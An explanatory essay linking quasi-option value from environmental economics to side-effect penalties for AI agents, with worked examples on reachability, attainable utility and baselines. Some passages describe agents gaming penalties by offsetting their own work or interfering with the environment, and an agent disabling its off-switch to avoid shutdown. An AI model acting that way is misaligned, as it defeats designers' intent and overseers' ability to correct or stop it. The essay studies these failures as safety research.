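# Economic option value and the design of AI agents that keep options open

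## What problem do the economist and the AI designer share?

In environmental economics, quasi-option value is the gain from being able to act on later information, given that nobody has yet taken an irreversible action. A government that leaves a valley undammed can still dam it ten years later, when it knows more about what the valley is worth, but building the dam now would give up that choice. In 1974 economists showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which the usual comparison of expected costs with expected benefits leaves out.

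Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on a similar problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Some have built option-preserving agents, whose objective includes both the reward for the task and a term for keeping states of the world reachable or goals attainable. They hope such an agent will avoid permanent damage that nobody thought to forbid.

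Both ideas concern a decision-maker who has to act now, when one of the available actions cannot be undone. They are unsure what is worth having, but may learn more about that before the next decision.

The problem changes if any of these conditions is missing. If engineers could restore a drowned valley as easily as they flooded it, the government could build the dam, see what happened and reverse course. If everyone already knew what the valley was worth, there would be nothing to find out. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes at the outset that delay gains nothing if nobody will ever learn more.

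### A valley and a vase

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, asked whether Hells Canyon on the Snake River should be kept for wilderness recreation or used for a hydroelectric project. They valued the power project by the money it would save over the next cheapest source of electricity. That saving shrinks over the life of a dam as cheaper plants replace old ones elsewhere. They argued that the value of the wilderness, by contrast, was rising, because growth in population, incomes and education was increasing demand for wild places.

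These trends cause trouble because a dam is harder to remove than to build. A planner should therefore sometimes hold back even when this year's benefits exceed this year's costs, because the planner would soon want to "undevelop" the canyon and could not. For Hells Canyon, Fisher and colleagues concluded that the developers should build at once or not at all.

The planner in that model learns nothing, though, because the benefits are expected values whose trends are known from the start. A real planner in 1972 had a further reason to hesitate, since the forecasts might be wrong and a few more years would help show whether they were. The 1974 papers added this reason to the analysis.

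*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but no designer will think of everything else in the office that the robot might ruin, such as the walls and the electrical sockets. Anything the reward leaves out counts for nothing, so even a tiny gain in speed can justify a lot of breakage.

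Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this kind of damage a side effect, meaning a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts breaking the vase, which the robot can walk round, with breaking eggs, which it must do to make an omelette. Both acts are permanent, but only breaking the vase is a mistake. A flat ban on irreversible actions would therefore be too crude for the robot, as a flat ban on dams would be for the planner.

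The planner knows that the future value of the canyon is uncertain and can include that uncertainty in the calculation. The ordinary robot does not account for such uncertainty because it treats its rule for scoring outcomes as complete, although its designer suspects that the rule has gaps.

### The vocabulary of the decision problem

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with five parts. The office example can illustrate each part.

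A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping left. Krakovna and colleagues also assume an action of doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the robot off for one step. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not change these probabilities.

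The *reward function* scores states or actions, and so defines what the designer is asking the agent to achieve. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. Economists discount future benefits in much the same way.

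A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step.

The valley fits this frame fairly well. Its states are "wild" and "dammed", its actions are "build" and "wait", and its rewards are the net benefits of each year. An action is irreversible if, after it, no policy can reach some state that was reachable before. No policy turns a dammed valley back into a wild one, or shards back into a vase. In practice, irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may one day grow that looks much like the original but has a different ecology.

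The basic model includes no uncertainty about the reward function. One way to add it is to use a *probability distribution over reward functions*, a list of candidate rules with a probability attached to each. Amodei and colleagues suggested this as one possible remedy for side effects. They proposed giving the agent starting probabilities under which a random change to the environment is more likely to be bad than good, on the grounds that the world as people have arranged it already suits them fairly well.

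Suppose that the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 2, and that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the owner values the vase at 10 and a 9 in 10 chance that the owner does not care about it. The probability-weighted average of these two candidate reward functions is the *expected reward function*, which assigns the vase a value of 1. A robot that must choose now and uses that average takes the shortcut, for an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1.

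If the robot can ask the owner first, it will take the shortcut only if the owner does not care, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is 0.8 more than it could expect without asking. That difference is the *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. The robot should accept at most 0.8 worth of delay or bother to get the answer before it chooses. For a lone decision-maker who maximises expected utility and gets the information free, this value is never negative, because it can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway.

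An answer that comes after the vase is broken may be just as accurate, but it is worth nothing to the robot in this example because no remaining choice depends on it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker is still free to postpone.

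Quasi-option value is therefore the value of information on the condition that the valley is still wild when the information arrives. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole and never exceeds it, at least when the choice is between full development and none.

### How each field arrived here

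For much of the twentieth century, American economists who studied natural resources cared mainly about using them well. According to Resources for the Future, the research institute where John Krutilla worked, he did more than anyone to change that. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that if people prefer a landscape untouched, that preference belongs in the economic calculation like any other, so the cost of a dam includes the wilderness lost to it. He testified to this effect in the controversy over Hells Canyon. He also argued that people can always develop a preserved landscape later but can't reverse development, which favours preservation, other things equal.

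Economists needed a model of uncertainty to work out how much the asymmetry is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty reduces a project's net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project to some extent. The French economist Claude Henry published two papers on the subject in the same year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) and another whose title included the phrase "irreversibility effect". The phrase now refers to the claim that the prospect of learning more should lead a decision-maker to choose the more flexible action now.

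The 1974 notion of option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher stresses, so it isn't quite a formal version of caution. A planner who cares only about the average outcome still gains by keeping the valley wild until the news comes in, because a later choice can be better informed. An older notion of "option value", which Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman introduced in 1971, does rest on people's dislike of risk.

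The AI work grew partly out of research on safe exploration. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some end badly. Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters that fly into the ground, and a cleaning robot that experiments with a wet mop and an electrical outlet. One response is to confine the agent to states in which it can reverse whatever it does. Several of the methods that Krakovna and colleagues build on similarly prevent the agent from taking any action that would make it too hard to return to the starting state.

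Safe exploration deals with accidents during learning. The side-effects problem remains after learning ends, because the robot that breaks the vase has learned its task perfectly well and the fault is in its reward function. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, note that an agent trained by safe methods on a wrong objective can still settle on an arbitrarily bad policy. Researchers who studied side effects kept the concern with being able to return to earlier states, but changed it from a rule about training into a penalty in the agent's reward.

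Turner and colleagues also justify the penalty in a way that an environmental economist would recognise. They describe reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct it after seeing what goes wrong. The correction is futile if the agent has already wrecked what the new reward function is about. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, which stays broken even if the designers quickly fix the reward function.

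This argument closely resembles the one for leaving the canyon alone, with the designers' correction taking the place of the planner's later knowledge. The comparison is an inference from the structure of the two problems. Amodei and colleagues borrow from economics when they discuss side effects, and describe avoiding them as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. They do not mention option value in that discussion.

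### Two ways to put a price on waiting

An economist who puts a value on waiting has to specify what the decision-maker might learn, how likely each piece of news is, when it will arrive and what the decision-maker would then do differently. The economist calculates the value of waiting from these assumptions, so quasi-option value is zero if the decision-maker has nothing to learn.

The AI designer usually proceeds in the opposite order. The designer picks a measure of lost options, multiplies it by a penalty coefficient (written λ, or β in some papers) and subtracts the product from the task reward. The formula has no term for what anyone will find out, or when. With the same coefficient and measure, a robot whose designers will review its reward function tomorrow gets the same penalty for breaking a vase as one whose designers will never look at it again. Turner and colleagues suggest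 that λ can, loosely speaking, express how far wrong the designers think the reward function might be, but the economist would also want to know the chance of discovering the error in time.

The robot's designer has a decent reason to leave learning out. The economist's calculation requires a list of the canyon's possible values, with a probability for each, and the designer's problem is that no such list is available. The 2019 argument is that an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the right goal too, even if nobody can yet say what that goal is. If so, a penalty may achieve much of what a model of learning would, with a fraction of the effort. This is an empirical claim, however, and it doesn't settle what exactly the penalty measures.

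In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) observed that there was no consensus on which formal problem side-effect penalties solve. They proposed one in which the agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and a human later reveals the true one. They compare this to a restaurant kitchen that prepares for a range of orders because it doesn't yet know what customers will want. This is a model of learning in the economist's sense, so the two traditions can be compared in some detail.

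The first question is whether the usual penalties for losing options are rough estimates of the value of future information or a flexibility premium, which applies whether or not anyone will learn anything. Another is how strong the penalty should be, and whether it should weaken as a correction becomes less likely. An agent that already reasons correctly about its own uncertainty may not need a separate penalty. It also matters whose options count, since a robot can keep its own choices open while closing off other people's. Doing nothing is not always safe either, because a vase may roll off the table while the robot waits.

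Economists have also found cases in which the prospect of learning more favours the *less* flexible choice. The last question is whether those cases predict where an option-preserving agent will go wrong.

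## How does economics price an option that is kept open?

Economists usually price an open option with a model that has two periods, now and later. Arrow, Fisher and Henry built the first versions in 1974. Hanemann later rewrote the model in cleaner notation, and *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses that notation to set out the whole argument in a few lines.

### The two-period model

A planner controls a tract of wild land and decides how much to develop in each period. The share developed now is d₁ and the share developed later is d₂. Irreversibility in the model means only that neither share can be negative, so the planner can add to the developed area but never shrink it.

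The planner knows the net benefit in the first period, B₁(d₁), which includes the gains from development and whatever the remaining wild land provides. The net benefit in the second period, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on the total area developed by then and on θ, which the planner does not yet know. For example, θ might be the medical value of an unstudied plant.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits change linearly with the share of the tract that is developed. Partial development is then never better than both extremes, so the planner only has to compare full development (d₁ = 1) with none (d₁ = 0).

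If the planner develops everything now, no choice remains for later. Writing E for an expected value, development is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

and learning θ afterwards makes no difference to this total.

If the planner preserves the land now, its value depends on what the planner will know when the second choice comes. A planner who still does not know θ has to choose blind, and preserving is worth

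V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

A planner who learns θ first can match the choice to the facts, and preserving is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

The two formulas differ only in the order of "max" and "E". The blind planner averages over every possible θ and then picks one action for all of them. The informed planner picks the best action for each θ, and the averaging comes afterwards. Quasi-option value is the difference:

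QOV = V̂(0) − V∗(0)

Like the value of any free information to a lone decision-maker, it cannot be negative.

The model assumes that information about θ comes from sources such as research on the tract's plants, not from developing the tract, for example by drilling the first oil well.

### The development example

Suppose that developing a site pays 2 now. In the next period a developed site pays either 10 or −12, with equal chance. Preserving the site pays 0 in each period, but the planner can still develop it in the second period and receive the same 10 or −12. (These later amounts are present values, so no further discounting is necessary.)

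Developing now is worth 2 + ½(10) + ½(−12) = 1.

If the planner preserves the site and learns nothing, developing it later has an expected payoff of −1, so the planner would leave it wild and preserving is worth 0. If the planner learns the outcome before deciding, the planner develops the site in the good case and leaves it wild in the bad case, so preserving is worth ½(10) + ½(0) = 5.

| | Nobody learns anything before period 2 | The planner learns the outcome before period 2 |
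|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 1 | 1 |
| Preserve now | 0 | 5 |
| Better choice | Develop | Preserve |

The quasi-option value is 5 − 0 = 5, which reverses the decision. The site's expected payoffs are the same in both columns, and the only difference is that the planner will know more before choosing again.

The planner in this example is neutral about risk, so treats a 50% chance of 10 as worth exactly 5. The gain comes from being able to act differently in the two cases. If the planner dislikes risk, Fisher and Hanemann's formulas still work with benefits measured in utility instead of money, and quasi-option value still can't be negative.

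Fisher and Krutilla (1983) point out in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that the older, risk-based option value, by contrast, can be negative, because preservation has its own risks. A valley without a dam may flood, and nearby towns may run short of power.

When there are only two possible outcomes and wild land pays 0 in both, quasi-option value is the smaller of the expected gain from developing later in the good case and the expected loss from developing later in the bad case. In the example these are 5 and 6, so quasi-option value is 5. It does not measure the disaster that the planner avoids by waiting.

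If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −12, quasi-option value is still 5. The planner would leave the site alone even without the news, so the news can add only the chance to develop if that turns out to be safe. A large possible harm is a reason to preserve the site, but the planner needs no theory of option value to account for it, because it is already included in the ordinary expected value of developing now, which is −493.

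### When the value is zero

If the planner will learn nothing before the second choice, V̂(0) and V∗(0) are equal and quasi-option value is zero, even though the action is permanent. In the development example, the planner should then develop and take the payoff of 1.

Quasi-option value is also zero if what the planner learns could not change the later choice. Suppose the bad outcome paid 1 instead of −12. The planner would want to develop later whatever the news, so the news would be worth nothing. Graham-Tomasi (1993), also titled *Quasi-Option Value*, proves a version of this for many periods and for resources that a planner can use up gradually. The value is positive only if some possible messages would be reasons for further extraction and others would be reasons against it.

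Weak evidence can fail this test even when it is accurate. In the example, developing later has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of the good outcome is above 12 in 22, or about 55%. If a survey will move that chance from 50% to either 46% or 54%, the planner will leave the site wild in both cases, so waiting for the survey gains nothing.

Finally, preservation earns no premium if the planner can undo the development at no cost. Showing this requires a slightly more general formula, which *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies to pollution control. The formula is the value of later information if the planner protects the environment now, minus its value if the planner does not. When development is permanent, the second value is zero and the formula gives the same answer as before.

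If restoration is free, the planner can develop now, learn the outcome, and then keep the site developed if it pays 10 or restore it if it would pay −12. Learning is worth 5 whether the planner develops or preserves, so the difference is zero. The planner should develop, because developing brings in 2 now and an expected 5 later, while preserving brings in an expected 5 in total.

Costly restoration is an intermediate case. If restoring the site costs 6, a planner who has developed it will restore it in the bad case and lose 6 instead of 12. Learning is then worth 3 after development and 5 after preservation, so the premium on preserving is 2. Waiting is still the better choice, because it is worth 5 and developing now is worth 4.

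### Why it differs from the value of information

The value of information in the whole decision is the value of the planner's best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it, and the two plans can start with different choices. In the development example, the best plan with learning is to preserve, worth 5, and the best plan without it is to develop, worth 1. The value of information is therefore 4, while quasi-option value is 5.

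In the abstract of his 1989 paper, Hanemann describes quasi-option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the whole problem. The value of information is a lower bound, since Fisher and Hanemann show that, in the all-or-nothing model, quasi-option value is always at least as large.

Their argument compares what the planner would do in each situation:

- A planner who would preserve with or without the prospect of learning gets the same figure from both calculations.
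- A planner who would develop without learning, but preserve with it, gets a smaller value of information. The news replaces a plan that was better than blind preservation. This is the development example, where that plan was worth 1.
- For a planner who would develop in either case, the value of information is zero, because the planner never uses it. Quasi-option value can still be positive.

Raising the immediate payoff from 2 to 8 illustrates the last case. Developing now is then worth 7, more than the 5 from preserving and learning. Quasi-option value is still 5 because it doesn't depend on the immediate payoff from developing, but the planner should develop now anyway.

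Economists have confused these quantities. In 1984 Myrick Freeman questioned whether quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. With the payoff of 8, the net benefit of preservation is 5 − 7 = −2, although quasi-option value is 5. A positive quasi-option value is therefore a reason to wait, but other considerations can outweigh it.

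### Partial development

So far the planner has had to develop everything or nothing. If benefits do not follow a straight line, the best choice may be to develop 30% of the tract, and the results become less tidy. Fisher and Krutilla report Hanemann's finding that the prospect of learning no longer guarantees less development now. (In 1980 Epstein had already given a condition under which it does.)

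The result still holds in some special cases. Suppose the tract is divided into plots, each with straight-line benefits, and developing one plot does not affect the benefits of any other. The planner can then treat each plot as a separate all-or-nothing choice. Expecting to learn more may lead the planner to spare a plot but never to develop an extra one, so the total developed area either falls or stays the same. Fisher and Krutilla think it plausible to divide a large or varied area in this way, but are less sure that the plots would be independent. For example, a road built to reach one plot may drive away the wildlife on the next.

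The definition of quasi-option value can also matter when development is partial. Arrow and Fisher presented it as the tax on development that would lead a planner who ignores learning to make the right choice. Others define it as a value of information. Graham-Tomasi notes that the two definitions agree when the choice is all or nothing but can disagree otherwise. The tax has to be right for the next hectare, so it depends on how learning changes the value of one more hectare of wild land, whereas a value of information compares the total value of two whole plans. Graham-Tomasi prefers the tax because it is more closely tied to the decision about how much to develop.

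### How to use it in a cost-benefit test

In the development example, a planner who forgets about learning compares 1 for developing with 0 for preserving, and develops. A tax of 5 on development changes the comparison to −4 against 0. Fisher and Krutilla get the same result with a subsidy of 5 for preservation, which makes it 1 against 5. In both versions preserving comes out ahead by 4, as it does when the planner takes learning into account.

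An ordinary cost-benefit test usually looks at a now-or-never choice. It takes the expected value of doing the project today, subtracts the expected value of never doing it, and approves the project if this net present value (NPV) is positive. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how to change the test. Going ahead now is strictly better than waiting if and only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

where SOV is what he calls the simple option value: the value of being able to do the project later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In the development example the NPV is 1 and the simple option value is 0, because a planner who learned nothing would not want to develop later. Since 1 is less than 5 + 0, the planner should wait.

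Planners can easily forget the simple option value, and one of Traeger's examples shows the mistake this can cause. A project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or 0, with equal chance, so its NPV is 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, doing the project one period later without learning is worth 0.9, which is the simple option value. Learning first lets the planner skip the failures, which raises the value of waiting to 1.35. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.45. A planner who compared only this 0.45 with the NPV of 1 would wrongly go ahead with the project now, because the full value of waiting is 1.35.

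Equivalently, the planner should go ahead now only if a delay would cost more than the learning it allows is worth. The cost of the delay, if nobody learned anything, is NPV minus the simple option value. Quasi-option value is the value that learning adds during the delay.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a case of this kind using a mix of real and invented numbers. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. If plant breeders could produce a perennial crop from it, farmers would no longer have to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preserving the habitat yields any such benefit. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, a ratio of about four to one in favour of development. Quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. Development should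 go ahead now only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop if they exceeded them at all.

The correction is right only if the analyst has left learning out. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is an output of a properly structured decision analysis, not a separately estimated input. An analyst who calculates that preserving with learning is worth 5, and then adds a quasi-option value of 5, counts the same gain twice.

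The mistake can change the decision. In the earlier version where developing yields 8 immediately and is worth 7 in total, preserving is worth 5, so the planner should develop. An analyst who counts learning twice would value preserving at 10 and recommend it instead.

The OECD manual similarly warns that quasi-option value is not a component of total economic value, the sum of an environmental asset's various benefits. But the manual defines quasi-option value differently, as the gain from waiting over the better of two immediate commitments, developing now or preserving forever. By that definition, the quasi-option value in the development example is 5 − 1 = 4. An analyst who used 4 as the tax on development would still make the right choice here, but would understate the advantage of preserving.

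Finance has its own version of the idea, the real-options value associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning given preservation, and real-options value as the net value of preservation given learning.

Economists have produced few estimates for real projects. The OECD manual describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest. But it mattered considerably less than more ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated how much compensation people would need to accept the improvement now instead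 of waiting a year to learn more about its value. This was more than 75% of what people would pay, on average, for options to improve the water. The sample was small, and a survey of lake users measures something slightly different from a planner's quasi-option value.

Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking the planner directly how much he or she would pay for information that arrives before the second decision, assuming the site is not developed now. They admit that this is a complicated question, but the person answering it would be a sophisticated decision-maker, not a member of the public.

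## How do reachability and attainable-utility penalties work?

Most penalties for side effects have the same form. At each step the agent receives

r − λ · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, λ is the penalty coefficient, s is the state the agent has just brought about, and s′ is the baseline, the state with which s is compared. The deviation measure d says how much worse off, or how different, s is from s′. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that this form covers most of the proposals in the literature.

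The designer wants λ large enough to protect the vase, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs for the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices because a bad choice of each causes a different kind of bad behaviour.

### Measuring lost options

The simplest measures use reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

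R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73. A state that no policy can reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the highest probability of ever getting to y. A designer who wants to penalise only permanent losses can use this undiscounted version. With a lower γᵣ, the agent also pays for making a state slower to reach.

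The most direct penalty is *unreachability*:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty is 0 if the agent is in the baseline state and 1 if it can never get there. It works poorly in the box environment, a small grid world in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. But the agent can't recreate the starting state on this route either, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. The penalty is therefore 1 on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

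Krakovna and colleagues call this fault insensitivity to magnitude. For the same reason, an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others. Krakovna conceded on the podcast AXRP that the box result depends on a quirk of the layout, but she thinks it reveals the important fact that there are degrees of irreversibility.

*Relative reachability* takes these degrees into account by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

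d = (1/|S|) Σ_z max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. The penalty is the average, over all states z, of how much less reachable z is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, with any gain in reachability counted as zero. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, while pushing it to the right rules out fewer, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the longer route.

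The measure can still become less sensitive as damage accumulates. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, and a state is a list of which ones are whole. Breaking one vase makes half of the possible states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the total to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to 0.999. Breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001 in total. Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss this case, which follows from counting the states, but they suggest that designers could weight some states more than others.

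*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty is the average change in how well the agent could do on each of them:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ | Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) |

Here n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility of state s under the i-th function, which is the most reward the agent could collect from s if that function defined its task. In the room with 100 vases, the designer could supply one auxiliary reward function for each vase, worth 1 if that vase survives. Each broken vase, including the hundredth, would then add 0.01 to the penalty.

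Relative reachability is nearly a special case of the attainable-utility penalty. If each auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state, the attainable utilities are reachabilities. However, the attainable-utility penalty counts gains as well as losses, while relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains partly so that an agent would not benefit from avoiding shutdown. A designer can use either measure and penalize losses alone or both gains and losses.

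Turner and colleagues proposed the measure as part of a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). They write it with Q-values. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward, under auxiliary function i, from taking action a in state s and then pursuing that function as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

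This is a sum, not an average. It also depends on arbitrary units, since multiplying an auxiliary reward function by 10 leaves its best policy unchanged but makes its contribution to the penalty ten times larger. They therefore divide by a scaling term, which can be the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

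The scaling gives λ a rough meaning. In most of the test environments, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the goal is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

The auxiliary reward functions don't have to include the one the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a single auxiliary reward function taken from a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's observations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of AUP: the designer has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward function, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do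 harm.

None of these measures can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones unless the designer supplies some information about what matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ fixes this. Auxiliary reward functions can express which changes are bad, but the designer then has to specify those functions correctly, which is the difficulty the penalty was supposed to avoid. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences.

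### What should the agent compare itself with?

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well enough if nothing else in the environment moves. To show how it fails when something else does, Krakovna and colleagues built the sushi environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square elsewhere in the room, and it can do so just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi.

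An ordinary agent has no reason to take the sushi off the belt. But an agent with a relative-reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline is penalized when the person eats the sushi, because every state that contains it becomes unreachable. The agent therefore removes the dish first. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, which means preventing changes that the agent did not cause and that nobody asked it to prevent.

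The cruder unreachability penalty does not cause interference here. The belt moves after every action, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, and the penalty is always 1. Krakovna considers this an artefact of the test and expects the penalty to cause interference in general.

The *inaction* baseline addresses interference by comparing the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. Krakovna and colleagues stress in their later work that this baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes it from a standard for judging an agent's performance.

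The vase environment illustrates a problem with this baseline. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty applies at every remaining step. After collecting the reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline.

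Whether this behavior occurs depends on the deviation measure. With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent receives no penalty for rescuing the vase, because it can still break the vase later and so has lost no options. With discounting, the broken-vase states are a few steps further away, and the small repeated penalty for this is enough to cause the behavior. The absolute form of attainable utility also penalizes the rescue.

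Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It takes the agent's earlier actions as given and compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. The penalty for doing nothing is therefore always zero. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. At the next step the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

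| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Misses delayed effects |

### Effects that arrive later

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt instead of taking one off. The vase is still whole right after the action, so the two present states differ little in a stepwise comparison. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent incurs no penalty for it.

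The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, which uses a model of the environment to project both states forward on the assumption that the agent does nothing further. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two projections at every future step, and give each state a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ is the state itself, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. V is whichever measure of value the penalty uses.

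For instance, suppose V is 1 while the agent can still have an intact vase and 0 afterwards. If the vase will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². Without the action it would be 1, so the penalty is the difference, γ², or 0.81 when γ is 0.9. The penalty for smashing the vase at once would be 1. Delayed breakage now carries a penalty, discounted for the delay.

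Turner and colleagues instead compare the projections at a single later step. In their example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step it stays on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent trying to stay on could wait one step and disable it then. A rollout compares staying on with being off, which raises the penalty to 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 that they used in their experiments.

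Rollouts have their own defects. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the projection assumes it will do nothing once in the air. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a more damaging example. An agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

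With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that wind will blow in and break it. The agent receives this penalty even if it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the door was never opened, so closing the door is worthwhile.

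Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the task itself. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to running the baseline from the start of the episode, and proposed using the task reward to prevent the unwanted offsetting. If the agent gets a reward for every step on which the vase is whole, and not just once for the rescue, it won't put the vase back on the belt.

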